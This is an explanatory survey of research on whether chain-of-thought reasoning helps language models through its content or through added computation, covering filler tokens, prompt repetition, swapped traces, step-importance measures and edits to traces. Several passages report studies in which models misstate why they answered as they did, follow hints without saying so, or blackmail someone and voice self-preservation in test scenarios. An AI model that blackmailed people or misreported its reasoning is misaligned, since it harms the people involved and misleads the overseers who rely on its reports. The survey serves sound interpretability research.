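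share restored = (score with filler − score answering at once) ÷ (score with trace − score answering at once)

Filler never exactly matches the computation that reasoning provides, because it adds room for parallel work but no serial depth. On a serial problem, we would therefore expect filler to recover well under 100% of the improvement from reasoning, even if computation were all that mattered.

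### The dots that did nothing

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran this control on a model with 175 billion parameters and eight multiple-choice benchmarks. They sampled 100 reasoning traces for each question, then replaced the trace with repeated ellipses, varying the length from zero to that of the longest trace in steps of five tokens. Accuracy did not rise on any benchmark and fell slightly on two. They concluded that extra computation alone did not explain why reasoning helped.

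On most of these benchmarks, written reasoning had helped little, so there was little gain for the dots to restore. It added 15.3 points on AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, but less than five points on six of the others, and it lowered the score on the eighth. The evidence therefore comes mainly from AQuA. The result could mean that the model needed the content of the trace, or that it had never learned to use the dots. Pfau and colleagues' small models also made no use of dots until their training data included examples of what to compute there.

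### Newer models gain from counting to 300

*Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (Greenblatt, 2025) repeated the test on newer models and got a different result. It used two sets of problems. The first contains 3,000 generated arithmetic expressions with five to seven operations, though some tests used only 600 of them. The second contains 907 fairly easy competition problems, mostly from an American middle-school contest and Hungarian high-school contests. A typical one asks in how many ways the police can handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles in pairs. Greenblatt assembled the second set because Claude Opus 4.5 could answer 80 to 90% of the problems in better-known collections without reasoning, regardless of difficulty, which suggests that it had memorised them.

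Greenblatt instructed the model to answer immediately with just a number, and explained that filler tokens would follow the problem "to give you extra space to process the problem". The prompt included ten examples, then the problem, then a line counting from 1 to some number N. For Claude models, Greenblatt also began the reply with "Answer:", so the model had no room to reason visibly. The other models did not allow this, so their prompts ended with "Answer:" instead.

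Claude Opus 4.5 answered 45.2% of the competition problems correctly without filler. Counting to 30 raised this to 49.0%, counting to 300 to 51.0%, and counting to 1,000 to 51.5%, but accuracy fell to 50.2% with counting to 3,000. The gain at 300 is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 4 × 10⁻⁷). Ellipses and 300 words of lorem ipsum, the scrambled Latin used as dummy text, worked about as well as numbers.

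With up to 12,000 tokens of real reasoning, the same model solved 90.6% of these problems. Filler produced (51.0 − 45.2) ÷ (90.6 − 45.2), or about 13%, of that gain. The two conditions differ greatly in length, but the filler score had stopped rising by 1,000, so more counting would probably not have closed the gap. Some of this model's gain from reasoning needs no meaningful text, but most of it needs something filler can't supply, either content or serial steps.

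Greenblatt also tried repeating the problem instead of adding filler. The table gives the change in accuracy, in points, for some of the models.

| Model | Arithmetic, counting to 100 | Arithmetic, problem given 10 times | Competition, counting to 300 | Competition, problem given 5 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +11.9 | +13.0 | +5.8 | +6.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +13.6 | +17.1 | +6.7 | +7.5 |
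| Gemini 3 Pro | −21.4 | +15.1 | +7.2 | +6.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | +1.2 | +8.3 | +2.1 | +4.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | −1.2 | −0.7 | +1.1 | +4.2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | +1.3 | +0.5 | +2.2 | +1.6 |
| GPT-4o | −0.8 | −0.7 | −0.8 | −0.1 |
| GPT-4 | −0.2 | +0.3 | +0.3 | −0.1 |

The two older OpenAI models gained nothing from either method, which fits the null result from 2023. The oldest model with a measurable gain was Claude Opus 3, which improved from 19.2% to 21.9% when the prompt contained each competition problem five times.

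Gemini 3 Pro's result on arithmetic was unusual. Its accuracy fell from 53.2% to 31.8% with filler (p = 4 × 10⁻¹⁶). Yet it gained 15 points when it was given the same expressions ten times, and counting improved its accuracy on the competition problems, so the extra positions can't be what hurt it. Putting a list of numbers between the problem and its answer may have interfered with the arithmetic, or it may have disrupted the format of the reply, but we can't tell which from accuracy alone. A test of only this model on this task would have led to the conclusion that filler is harmful.

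Greenblatt's problems involve a lot of arithmetic, even the ones a person would find hard for other reasons. Filler may help only with the arithmetic, and Greenblatt says the results are fully consistent with that.

### Does filler just tell the model that the problem is hard?

A reader of Greenblatt's post suggested another explanation. Models are sensitive to small details of a prompt, and a line promising extra space to process the problem might simply signal that a careful, correct answer is expected. In that case the filler would be doing the work of an instruction, with no extra computation involved. Greenblatt tested this on Claude Opus 4.5 by varying the announcement and the filler separately:

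| Announcement in the prompt | Filler present? | Accuracy on competition problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 45.2% |
| "Filler tokens", giving extra space | No | 45.8% |
| None | Yes | 50.4% |
| "Distractor tokens" | Yes | 51.1% |
| "Filler tokens", giving extra space | Yes | 51.1% |

Announcing filler without including any raised accuracy by 0.6 percentage points, or about five of the 907 problems, while including filler without explaining it raised accuracy by 5.2 points. This rules out the announcement as the cause of the improvement.

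Not telling the model what the filler is for doesn't quite rule out that the filler acts as a cue. A long string of numbers is unusual in a prompt, and the model might respond to it even without an explanation. A better test is to put the filler before the question, where it is just as conspicuous but the model can't use those positions to work on a question it hasn't reached.

*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) reports this comparison for Claude Opus 4.5, with the word "pause" as filler. On four-digit multiplication, the model scored 71.8% without filler, 73.4% with filler before the question and 80.7% with filler after it. On multi-step arithmetic, the scores were 45.8%, 44.2% and 52.5%. Removing the hint about filler from the prompt again changed little. Almost all of the benefit for this model therefore depends on the filler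 coming after the question. That is hard to explain if the filler helps by signalling that the problem is difficult.

### Repeating the question is not filler

Repeating the problem and counting are different controls, even though they helped Claude Opus 4.5 about equally. The repeated question has content, and there is a specific reason why a second copy should help.

Suppose a prompt lists 50 names and then asks for the 25th. The model processes the names before it reaches the question. If the prompt is repeated, the names in the second copy come after the first copy's question, so the model can use the question when processing them. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2025) tested this repetition in early 2025 on seven models that were asked not to reason. On the list of names, it raised Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy from 21% to 97%.

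Repeating the prompt significantly improved performance in 47 of 70 combinations of model and test, and significantly reduced it in none. Leviathan and colleagues used a lenient threshold (p < 0.1), but if repetition had no effect, that threshold would produce only about seven significant results, split between gains and losses. Gains on multiple-choice questions were larger when the answer options came before the question, as one would expect if repetition helps because the model processes the second copy of the options with the question already in context.

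They also padded the prompt with periods to the same length as the repeated version, and this did not help. This may be partly because most of the models were older than those that gained from filler in Greenblatt's tests, and partly because the prompt told them to ignore the periods as irrelevant. That instruction probably had little effect, since calling the filler a distraction made no difference to Claude Opus 4.5.

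When Leviathan and colleagues let the models reason step by step, repeating the prompt made almost no difference, with five gains, one loss and 22 ties. They point out that reasoning often begins by restating the question, so part of a trace's benefit may come simply from repeating the prompt. That benefit depends on the trace's content, because filler dots would not provide it, but it has little to do with working through a problem.

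### Seventeen kinds of filler

If only the number of extra positions mattered, their content should make no difference. Baherwani and colleagues tested this with 17 kinds of filler, including counting, Fibonacci numbers, digits of pi, animal names, American states and random tokens. Each filler sequence was the same for every problem, so none could carry information about an answer. They adjusted the sequences to about the same number of tokens for each model and tested each condition on the same 1,000 problems.

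For Qwen3-235B, the effect of filler depended heavily on the kind of filler and the number of examples in the prompt, and also on the task. On four-digit multiplication, the fillers that lowered accuracy most with no examples tended to raise it most with five or ten. At one filler length, 13 of the 17 kinds lowered accuracy without examples, while all 17 raised it with ten. With ten examples, every kind of filler helped the model count the variables in a piece of code, but none helped it with multi-step arithmetic.

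They then compared 13 models using one filler, the numbers 1 to 100, and ten examples. Some of the results:

| Model | Arithmetic, without → with filler | Multiplication, without → with filler |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% → 57.0% | 71.8% → 81.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% → 61.7% | 96.0% → 97.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% → 32.7% | 70.6% → 77.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6% → 14.1% | 77.0% → 82.7% |
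| GLM-5 | 11.9% → 13.4% | 42.2% → 39.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0% → 9.7% | 69.6% → 69.2% |

The arithmetic result for Claude Opus 4.5 closely matches Greenblatt's, which was 46.8% without filler and 58.7% with it. A single kind of filler is a poor test, since counting did not improve Qwen3-235B's multiplication but other fillers did.

The largest gain in the study is misleading. Claude Opus 4.6 appeared to improve from 61.7% to 91.7% on arithmetic, but its interface does not let researchers begin the reply, and it reasoned in words in roughly 90% of its filler responses despite being told not to. Baherwani and colleagues discarded those responses. As they acknowledge, the remaining ones were probably answers to easier problems, on which the model was less likely to reason. Their results for Claude Opus 4.5 show how large this bias can be. When that model produced its own filler, it reasoned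 in 61% of responses and scored 67.4% on the rest. When the researchers prevented it from reasoning by starting its answer, it scored 57 to 58%. Its gain over the 45.8% baseline was therefore about 12 points, but discarding responses would have made it look like 22.

Filler can also break a model's answers. Qwen3.5-397B scored 90.6% on multiplication with ten examples and no filler. Filler made of Fibonacci numbers raised the score by 1.5 points, but animal names, fruits and the NATO alphabet lowered it to zero or nearly zero. The score fell because the model abandoned the short answer format and wrote very long outputs, not because it had lost the ability to multiply. Filler containing only a quarter animal names was enough to cause this. A smaller disruption of the same kind could go unnoticed while lowering a score by a few points.

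Jang, Yang and Augenstein (2025), in *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time*, added spaces, tabs, dashes, periods and other characters to prompts for open-weight models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. The smallest model gained most, by up to 12.4 points on multiple-choice questions. They infer that filler makes up for a small model's limited capacity. Greenblatt found nearly the reverse, that only fairly capable models benefited from filler.

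The two findings may not concern the same effect. The 12.4-point gain is the best result from many combinations of character and length, so it is partly luck. Jang and colleagues also scored the multiple-choice questions by comparing the probabilities of the option letters, and a weak model could score higher on that measure if the filler merely reduced its bias towards one letter. With more than 1,024 filler tokens, accuracy fell to between 20 and 30% in almost every case, about what guessing among four options would give.

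### Why DeepSeek V3 gains in one study and hardly at all in another

In Greenblatt's tests, DeepSeek V3's score rose with filler from 16.7% to 18.0% on arithmetic (p = 0.34) and from 28.2% to 30.4% on competition problems (p = 0.03). The second result is suggestive at best, because 34 such comparisons would produce about one p-value that low by chance. In *Reading Between the Dots*, a version of the same model rose from 31.1% to 61.0% with filler.

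The most obvious difference is the task. The big gain came on systems of equations with nonsense names. A prompt might state that bec = 50 and cad = 2 × bec − 21, mix in some irrelevant variables, and ask for 2 × cad − 29. The model has to find the right definitions, get 79 for cad and then 129 for the answer. One of Greenblatt's expressions looks like this:

(77 − (−56)) − (−65 − (((−35 × 23) // 30) × −68))

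Here "//" means division rounded down. The inner product is −805, division gives −27, multiplication gives 1,836, and two subtractions then lead to 2,034. The model has to do these five operations in order, and filler doesn't give it more layers to do them in. The equations take four simpler operations on smaller numbers, and much of their difficulty may lie in finding the relevant definitions among the irrelevant ones, which is work a model can spread over many positions.

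Other results from the same experiments support this explanation, because they hold the model and the style of prompt fixed while the task changes:

| Task | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Add a number to one remembered fact | 54% → 72% | Not reported |
| Add two remembered facts | 21.1% → 24.1% | 27.3% → 35.6% |
| Name a letter in a city or element that the model must identify | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
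| Systems of equations (an easier version for Kimi K2) | 31.1% → 61.0% | 18.4% → 36.4% |

DeepSeek V3's gain ranges from 3 to 30 points. Its gain on two remembered facts is about as small as the ones Greenblatt measured. Baherwani and colleagues found a similar split in DeepSeek V3.2, a later model, which gained 7.3 points on multiplication and lost 1.8 on multi-step arithmetic.

A small average gain can also hide many changes in individual answers. With counting filler, DeepSeek V3 went from wrong to right on 135 of the 1,500 two-fact questions. The reported p-value of about 0.0005 implies that roughly 80 others went from right to wrong.

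The kind of filler probably doesn't explain the conflicting results, because dots, counting and the alphabet all gave DeepSeek V3 similar gains in *Reading Between the Dots*, although scrambled sequences did about 10 points worse on one-fact addition. But the prompts also differed, with five examples in one study and ten in the other, and the Qwen3-235B results show how much that can matter. Running Greenblatt's arithmetic and the systems of equations through the same prompt on the same copy of the model would settle how much of the difference is due to the task, but nobody has done this.

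### What else filler changes

Two results show that filler can raise a model's score even when the model doesn't use the extra positions to work on the question.

Shi, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains*, put a long string of slashes before the question, where the model can't use those positions to work on it. Average scores over five runs still rose for all six models on both MATH-500 and the 2024 AIME. Most of the gains were small, from 0.3 to 2.6 points on MATH-500 and from 0.2 to 5.2 on AIME's 30 questions.

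Shi and colleagues attribute the gains to how attention works. At each position, a model divides a fixed total of attention among the tokens so far. A thousand slashes each take a tiny share, which leaves a little less for every real word and adds nearly the same small shift to each word's internal values. In the first layer, this makes fewer of those values close to zero. They got similar gains without filler by directly moving near-zero values away from zero. If they are right, filler can help a model without being used to work on the problem.

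Baherwani and colleagues found something similar in Qwen3-235B. With no examples in the prompt, counting filler raised the model's multiplication score from 57.3% to 60.9%. When they blocked the filler positions from attending to anything before them, including the question, the score was still 60.7%. Nearly all of the gain must therefore have come from something other than work on the particular problem, such as the shift in attention or the change in the answer's position relative to the question.

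These results don't carry over to every model. Claude Opus 4.5 and the models in *Reading Between the Dots* gained little or nothing from filler placed before the question. It is therefore worth testing filler both before and after the question each time. If it helps equally in both places, the model is probably not using it to compute an answer. If it helps only after the question, extra computation is a more likely explanation, though that computation could take several forms, including parallel attempts at the answer.

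When filler doesn't help, the result is harder to interpret than when it does. The model may have needed the meaning of the trace, but it may instead have needed serial steps, a different kind of filler, or more examples. It may also have broken its answer format or never learned to use filler. The last possibility is difficult to test by training. Baherwani and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-235B on multiplication while it produced its own filler. Its accuracy without filler rose substantially, but adding filler after training improved accuracy by only 0.4 points, which was not distinguishable from zero on 10,000 problems. Fine-tuning it on filler sequences from Claude Opus 4.5 did not transfer the benefit either.

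Filler also has little effect when added to a real reasoning trace. Wang gave six models a concise worked solution and padded it with fluent but irrelevant text. The padding changed accuracy by between −2.5 and +4.9 points. A wordier solution of similar length, which spelled out the same reasoning more fully, scored 2 to 25 points higher than the padded one. Length alone can't account for that difference. But irrelevant text may also distract a model, which could mask a small benefit from the computation that the extra tokens allow. Wang therefore leaves open how much the extra computation contributes.

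## Altering what the reasoning says

Replacing a trace with filler removes both its meaning and its resemblance to reasoning. Researchers can also keep text that looks like reasoning but make it wrong or irrelevant. Some train a new model on the altered traces, while others alter a trace while an already trained model is writing it. Results from the two methods need different interpretations, because a model can adapt to bad text during training.

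### Training on another problem's reasoning

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. For the first model, each training example contained a maze, a correct path and a trace listing the cells explored by A*, a standard search algorithm. For the second, they kept the correct paths but replaced each trace with one from an unrelated maze. They trained a third model on mazes and correct paths without traces.

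| Training data | New mazes solved | Valid traces among correct solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Path only | 10.0% | No traces |
| Correct trace and path | 79.9% | 97.7% |
| Another maze's trace and correct path | 83.3% | 0% |

With a different type of maze, swapped traces did better still, at 89.1% compared with 56.2% for correct ones.

A trace from another maze contains no information about the current one, so the written steps can't have supplied useful intermediate results. They may have given the model more positions to compute over, as dots did on 3SUM. They may also have helped during training, since predicting the traces gave the model far more practice with coordinates and moves. Training another model on paths preceded by filler of the same length would help separate these explanations, because filler would add the same number of positions without giving the model that extra practice.

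The benefit of swapped traces did not carry over to a pretrained model. Valmeekam and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on the same three kinds of data, and it solved 99.7% of mazes after training on paths alone, 100% with correct traces and 98.0% with swapped ones. On a type of maze it had not trained on, the scores were 78.2%, 99.3% and 76.6%, so only correct traces improved on paths alone. The researchers describe these results as largely consistent with the first experiment because swapped traces raised accuracy far above the model's 1.3% before fine-tuning, but training on paths alone did so too.

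*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) repeated the swap with artificial school mathematics problems, in which a program can check every step. Each problem defines a chain of quantities, such as the number of manatees in each salt marsh, and asks for one of them. The researchers trained the models from scratch on problems with up to 15 operations.

| Training trace | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 23 operations |
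|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0% | 98.8% | 58.0% |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 60.1% |
| First 30% of sentences scrambled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 27.8% |
| None | 87.6% | 24.7% | 17.7% |
| From another problem | 81.7% | 19.9% | 17.4% |

The swapped traces did not help on problems of familiar length. Puduppully and colleagues emphasise that the model with swapped traces still solved 82% of them, but the model with no trace solved 88%. On the longest problems, both models scored only slightly above the roughly 15% that a model would get by always answering zero. Puduppully and colleagues suggest that swapped traces worked for mazes because the unfamiliar mazes only changed the layout of a fixed grid, while longer mathematics problems need more steps in sequence, which irrelevant text can't supply.

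The scrambled traces show that a trace can help without being a readable derivation. None of the models trained on them wrote a trace that passed the checker, yet scrambling the first 10% of sentences barely hurt performance. The scrambled block still contained all the names and numbers, and it covered only the opening steps, which are probably the easiest for a model to work out without writing them down.

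Even for the model trained on correct traces, 0.5% of correct answers at 15 operations and 31.6% at 23 followed an invalid trace. An invalid trace does not show that the model found the answer by some other route. Of the 750 invalid traces at 23 operations, 353 contained an error that could not affect the result, because the model used a wrong quantity that happened to have the right value or later multiplied the wrong value by zero. The checker could not parse another 352, so it is unclear how the model reached those answers.

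### Why a retrained model is a special case

Training on swapped traces teaches a model to ignore what it has written, because anything it copied from the trace would concern the wrong maze. If the model then does well, it does not need a meaningful trace for that task. A model trained on correct traces may have learned to rely on the results it wrote earlier, and could fail if someone changed one of them. To find out, researchers have to alter that model's own traces.

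Results from mixed training data support this interpretation. As Valmeekam and colleagues swapped a larger share of the traces, accuracy fell, then recovered as the share approached 100%. They conclude that consistency matters more than correctness. A model can learn to ignore traces that are always irrelevant more easily than it can learn when to rely on traces that are only sometimes right.

Pretrained models tolerate many errors in the traces used to fine-tune them. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025), a model fine-tuned on correct traces averaged about 66% across several benchmarks. Using only traces that ended in a wrong answer lowered the average by 3.2 points, and corrupting 70% of the digits lowered it by 4.3. Deleting, inserting or shuffling whole steps lowered it much more. The model could presumably already do arithmetic, so it may have learned from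 the traces how to organise a long solution and supplied the right digits itself.

*Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025) found similar results in question answering, where models fine-tuned on incorrect traces with correct answers scored highest on one dataset and about the same as the others on two more. According to *Shape of Thought* (2025), model-written traces with wrong final answers can be better training data than correct human-written ones, possibly because their style is closer to what the trained model would write. A trace with a wrong final answer can also contain many correct steps. *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026) can separate some of these factors because its 361 training sets vary the type of error, where it begins, how many examples contain it, and whether it affects the trace, the answer or both.

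### Masking the summaries

A smaller change is to remove the meaning from one part of each trace. In *Structured Thoughts for Improved Reasoning and Context Pruning*, Sarwar, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) divided a million mathematics traces into blocks of working and had another model write a short summary after each block. An eight-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on these traces averaged 73.6% on seven benchmarks, compared with 71.0% when fine-tuned on the original traces. As a compute-matched control, they replaced each token in the summaries with a mask symbol. The model trained on these traces scored 72.2%.

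By these averages, the masked summaries account for 1.2 of the 2.6 points gained, or nearly half. Sarwar and colleagues conclude that length alone does not fully explain the improvement and that the content of the summaries may have helped. But 1.3 of the 1.4 points between the full and masked versions come from two small competition sets, where the full version solved only three more problems: two of the 30 in one set and one of the 40 in the other. On the other five benchmarks, the two versions scored almost the same.

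In a separate test, Sarwar and colleagues trained the model to continue after software deleted each finished block of working, keeping only its summary. Accuracy fell from 73.6% to 67.2%. The model could therefore do much of its reasoning from the summaries alone, though their stored internal values still reflected the deleted working.

### Planting a reason in the trace

Altering a trained model's reasoning trace tests whether the model uses what it has written. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked three open-weight models for 50 lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Each list had one item that the models almost always included, such as Einstein in the list of scientists. They then began the model's trace with a sentence stating a decision to leave that item out. The sentence gave either a mild reason,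 such as pseudoscientists' misuse of Einstein's name, or an extreme one, such as a hatred of humans. They collected 45,000 responses.

| Model | Expected item included, no hint | Mild reason planted | Extreme reason planted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 43.6% | 26.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 7.1% | 8.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 13.9% | 7.8% |

The question was the same in every condition, so the planted sentence must have caused the change. This is strong evidence that the content of a trace can determine an answer. It doesn't show that content is why reasoning raises accuracy, because the lists have no correct answers and the planted sentence stated outright what the answer should leave out. A step in a calculation usually affects the answer less directly.

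When Hao and colleagues asked the models why they had omitted the item, the models gave the extreme planted reason only about 8% of the time. They usually offered an unrelated explanation, such as wanting to cover a range of fields. Asking a model why it gave an answer is therefore a poor substitute for changing the trace and observing the result.

### The importance of a single step

To measure how much a naturally written step contributes, researchers can stop the trace just before the step and let the model finish many times, then do the same just after it. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, define a step's importance as the difference between the two success rates:

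importance = P(correct | text up to and including the step) − P(correct | text before the step)

If 26 of 50 continuations reach the right answer from just before a step, and 47 of 50 do from just after it, the step's importance is 0.94 − 0.52 = 0.42. A negative value means that the step made success less likely. Du and colleagues measured an importance of about 0.42 for a step in a geometry problem where the model raised a possible error in the coordinates of one point. An earlier step, where it raised a possible error in the problem set-up, had no effect.

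With only 50 continuations, these estimates are noisy. If the true success rate is 50% before and after a step, the two estimates will still differ by at least 0.1 about a third of the time. A trace can have hundreds of steps, so Du and colleagues looked for lasting shifts in the success rate instead of testing each step separately. They also used a version of the formula that replaces the correct answer with the original trace's answer. By that measure, only 1.8% of steps written by Qwen3-1.7B with thinking off clearly changed the probability of that answer by more than 0.1.

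Language models that read the traces were bad at identifying these steps. The best untrained judge reached about a ninth of the highest score possible given the measurement noise. Du and colleagues then trained models for the task, but in responses that ended correctly, only 8 to 16% of the steps these models ranked in the top 0.5% were important. In incorrect responses, the figure was 55 to 60%, perhaps because a final step that states a wrong answer is easy to spot. Human readers might do better, but the wording of a step is an unreliable guide to its effect.

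A step can have an importance of zero even if the model would fail without it. If a model always writes "17 × 24 = 408" at a certain point, its success rate just before that point already takes the calculation into account, so writing the line doesn't change the rate.

The same issue affects another of Du and colleagues' conclusions. The share of responses whose chance of success was above one half from start to finish was 24% with thinking off and 61% with thinking on. They conclude that thinking helps by ensuring that more problems are effectively solved before the response begins. But they estimated the chance of success at the start by letting the model write all of its reasoning, so a high value could mean that the reasoning to come is reliable, not that the model already has the answer. Forcing the model to answer immediately would distinguish these possibilities.

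### Planning or calculation?

The way importance is measured can reverse the order in which steps appear to matter. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) studied 20 traces from a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. When they interrupted the trace after each sentence and forced an answer, calculations changed the answers most. When they let the model continue reasoning instead, sentences that set a plan or expressed doubt mattered more than calculations.

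One of their problems asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the model initially works towards an answer of 20. The correct answer is 19, because the first 6 becomes 0110 and the leading zero doesn't count. A sentence that suggests checking the number's size another way could lead the model to the correct answer, even if the sentence itself calculates nothing. Forcing an answer straight after that sentence would miss its effect, because the model would not yet have done the check.

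Bogdan and colleagues also excluded replacement sentences that were too similar in meaning to the original. Otherwise the model could paraphrase a sentence and reach the same answer, and the sentence would look unimportant. Their ranking may not hold for every model. In Du and colleagues' data from Qwen3-1.7B with thinking on, calculations and expressions of doubt were among the steps most likely to matter in correct responses.

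### Deleting steps and fitting equations

Generating many continuations is expensive. Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, developed a cheaper method called AttriCoT, which doesn't generate new text. It deletes one piece of the prompt or trace at a time and measures how probable the model finds each later piece of the original text. It then fits an equation for each later piece t:

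average log-probability of t ≈ c + Σ b_j · z_j

Here z_j is 1 if an earlier piece j is present and 0 if it is missing, and b_j is the influence of piece j on t. The constant c is the predicted value with every earlier piece missing. If deleting a line lowers the average log-probability of the next line from −0.3 to −1.8, the deleted line's influence on the next is 1.5. The coefficients show which steps depend on which.

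To test the map, Wei and colleagues deleted the pieces that AttriCoT ranked highest and measured how much less probable the later text became. On GSM8K, the effect was 41 to 131% larger than when they deleted pieces using the best ranking from a language model asked to judge importance. This is further evidence that judgements based on reading a trace can be misleading, but the test favours AttriCoT because it measures almost the same thing AttriCoT uses to rank the pieces.

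Deleting one piece at a time can also make repeated information look unimportant. If two lines both state that the total is 408, the model can still read the number after either one is deleted. Wei and colleagues added some deletions of two pieces at once, which improved the rankings slightly, but a linear equation still can't represent a case where either line is enough. AttriCoT also explains why the model wrote a particular text, which may differ from why its answer was correct.

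### Are edited traces too unnatural?

The main objection to these edits is that they produce traces the model would never write. A model might ignore a planted sentence because it doesn't fit, or correct it a line later, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that such content doesn't matter. An odd sentence could also have an unusually large effect.

One response is that models rarely notice edits. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) found that reasoning models detected changes to their traces with very modest accuracy, and were about as accurate on traces from other models. This is only weak reassurance, because Hao and colleagues showed with follow-up questions that text can influence a model even when the model doesn't report it.

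In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) tested the objection in scenarios where a model could blackmail someone or expose private information. They inserted sentences that expressed doubt, raised ethical concerns or suggested alternatives. Sentences written by hand or taken from other traces barely changed the rate of blackmail. They then sampled many possible next sentences from the model at the same point and kept those with the intended meaning. These had much larger effects, and some eliminated blackmail.

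The model continues from the text alone, so a given sentence has the same effect whether a researcher typed it or the model produced it. Resampling therefore works by selecting sentences that fit the context, which may also express the idea more strongly. Handwritten edits remain useful for testing content that the model would almost never produce, such as a wrong digit in a simple sum, because resampling can't easily generate it.

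When Macar and colleagues replaced a sentence by resampling, the model sometimes expressed the same idea later, which hid the effect of removing it. They therefore kept resampling until the idea was absent from the rest of the trace. Statements of a plan were hard to eliminate, but removing them had large effects. Statements about self-preservation disappeared after one to four attempts, and removing them made almost no difference.

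Another of their experiments changed a trace's content without any handwritten text. They gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer and selected 40 traces that followed the hint without mentioning it. They then removed the hint from the question, kept the first part of each trace and let the model continue. The more of the trace they kept, the more often the model chose the hinted answer, usually with no sudden jump at any one sentence. Some increase was likely anyway, since they had selected traces that ended in that answer. But the hint was no longer in the prompt, so only the written reasoning could have carried its influence.

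## Combining the controls: why thinking helps with simple factual questions

Writing out steps is obviously useful in a long calculation, but thinking also improves answers to questions that have no steps, such as "In what year did the National Inventors Hall of Fame induct Mary Engle Pennington?" The model has to recall the year because it can't deduce it. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tried to explain this improvement by running several controls on the same model and questions.

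### A gain without steps

They used two sets of 1,000 questions. One was SimpleQA-Verified, which covers a wide range of facts. The other used four templates from EntityQuestions, which ask for a book's author, a person's spouse, a musician's label or a product's manufacturer. They chose these templates because the answers are hard to guess. They sampled 100 answers per question from Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B, with thinking on and off. Thinking raised pass@k for all three models on both sets, and in some cases nearly doubled it.

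Thinking doesn't seem to help mainly by breaking the questions into steps. About 90% of the questions in SimpleQA-Verified are labelled single-step, and those labelled as multi-step or as requiring reasoning did not clearly gain more than the rest. That second group is small and its confidence intervals are wide, so breaking questions into steps may still help with a few of them.

### What each condition rules out

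Gekhman and colleagues ran the remaining experiments on Gemini 2.5 Flash alone.

| Condition | What comes before the answer | Rival explanation it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Long dummy, thinking on | "Let me think." repeated to the length of the original trace | The gain needs the trace's content |
| Short dummy, thinking on | "Let me think." once | The model simply answers better in its "on" mode |
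| Facts, thinking on | A short list of facts from the trace, in place of the trace | The gain needs the rest of the trace, such as search plans |
| Facts, thinking off | The same list, in the prompt | Facts help only in the "on" mode |
| Dummy facts, on and off | A sentence without facts, repeated to the length of the list | The list helps only by adding tokens |

The short dummy controls for a confound that most filler experiments ignore. If a hybrid model had more training with thinking on, it might answer better in that mode even when its trace is almost empty. The long dummy has the same advantage, so only the difference between the two can be attributed to length. The model did better with the long dummy than with the short one on both sets of questions.

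Dummy text gives the model more positions to compute over but no more sequential steps, so the useful computation must be something the model can spread over many positions, such as following several associations in parallel. This conflicts with Gekhman and colleagues' suggestion that the extra tokens let the model get around the depth limit of a single pass.

The benefit of dummy text on SimpleQA-Verified grew, with small fluctuations, up to 2,048 tokens and then fell at 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384. The benefit of filler had levelled off in a similar way on Greenblatt's mathematics problems. Dummy text did not match a real trace at any length, so Gekhman and colleagues next examined the content of the traces.

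The traces mostly listed candidate answers, recalled related facts or described a search the model could not carry out, and they rarely contained derivations. Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted the facts, and further steps removed any that restated the question or directly answered it. One question asked for the 10th king of Nepal, and the trace had listed all ten. The filter removed the statement about the tenth. Given the remaining facts and no thinking, the model correctly named Birendra, but with dummy text of the same length it named the seventh king.

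On both sets, facts worked better than dummy facts whether thinking was on or off. On EntityQuestions with thinking on, the short list worked as well as the full trace. Gekhman and colleagues call this factual priming, by analogy with how thinking of one concept helps people remember related ones.

### How much of the gain dummy text restores

For single answers, dummy text alone restores most of the gain:

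| | Thinking off | Long dummy | Thinking on | Share of gain restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA-Verified | 20.6% | 26.2% | about 27.9% | about 77% |
| EntityQuestions | 45.7% | 55.4% | about 56.9% | about 87% |

The shares are approximate because the thinking-on figures come from a separate analysis, which left out 25 questions from the first set and 39 from the second. Depending on how the model did on those questions, the true share could be 62 to 85% for the first set and 75 to 108% for the second. The shares also include any benefit of the "on" mode itself. Gekhman and colleagues show the short dummy's results only as curves, without exact single-answer figures, so one can't subtract that benefit precisely.

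These shares seem to conflict with a later summary by two of the researchers, Gekhman and Herzig (2026), who wrote in *Thinking to recall* that a short list of recalled facts recovers most of the gains from reasoning. Both claims can be true, partly because the shares don't have to add up to 100%. The list also supplies extra tokens, and for some questions either the facts or dummy text may be enough for the model to answer correctly.

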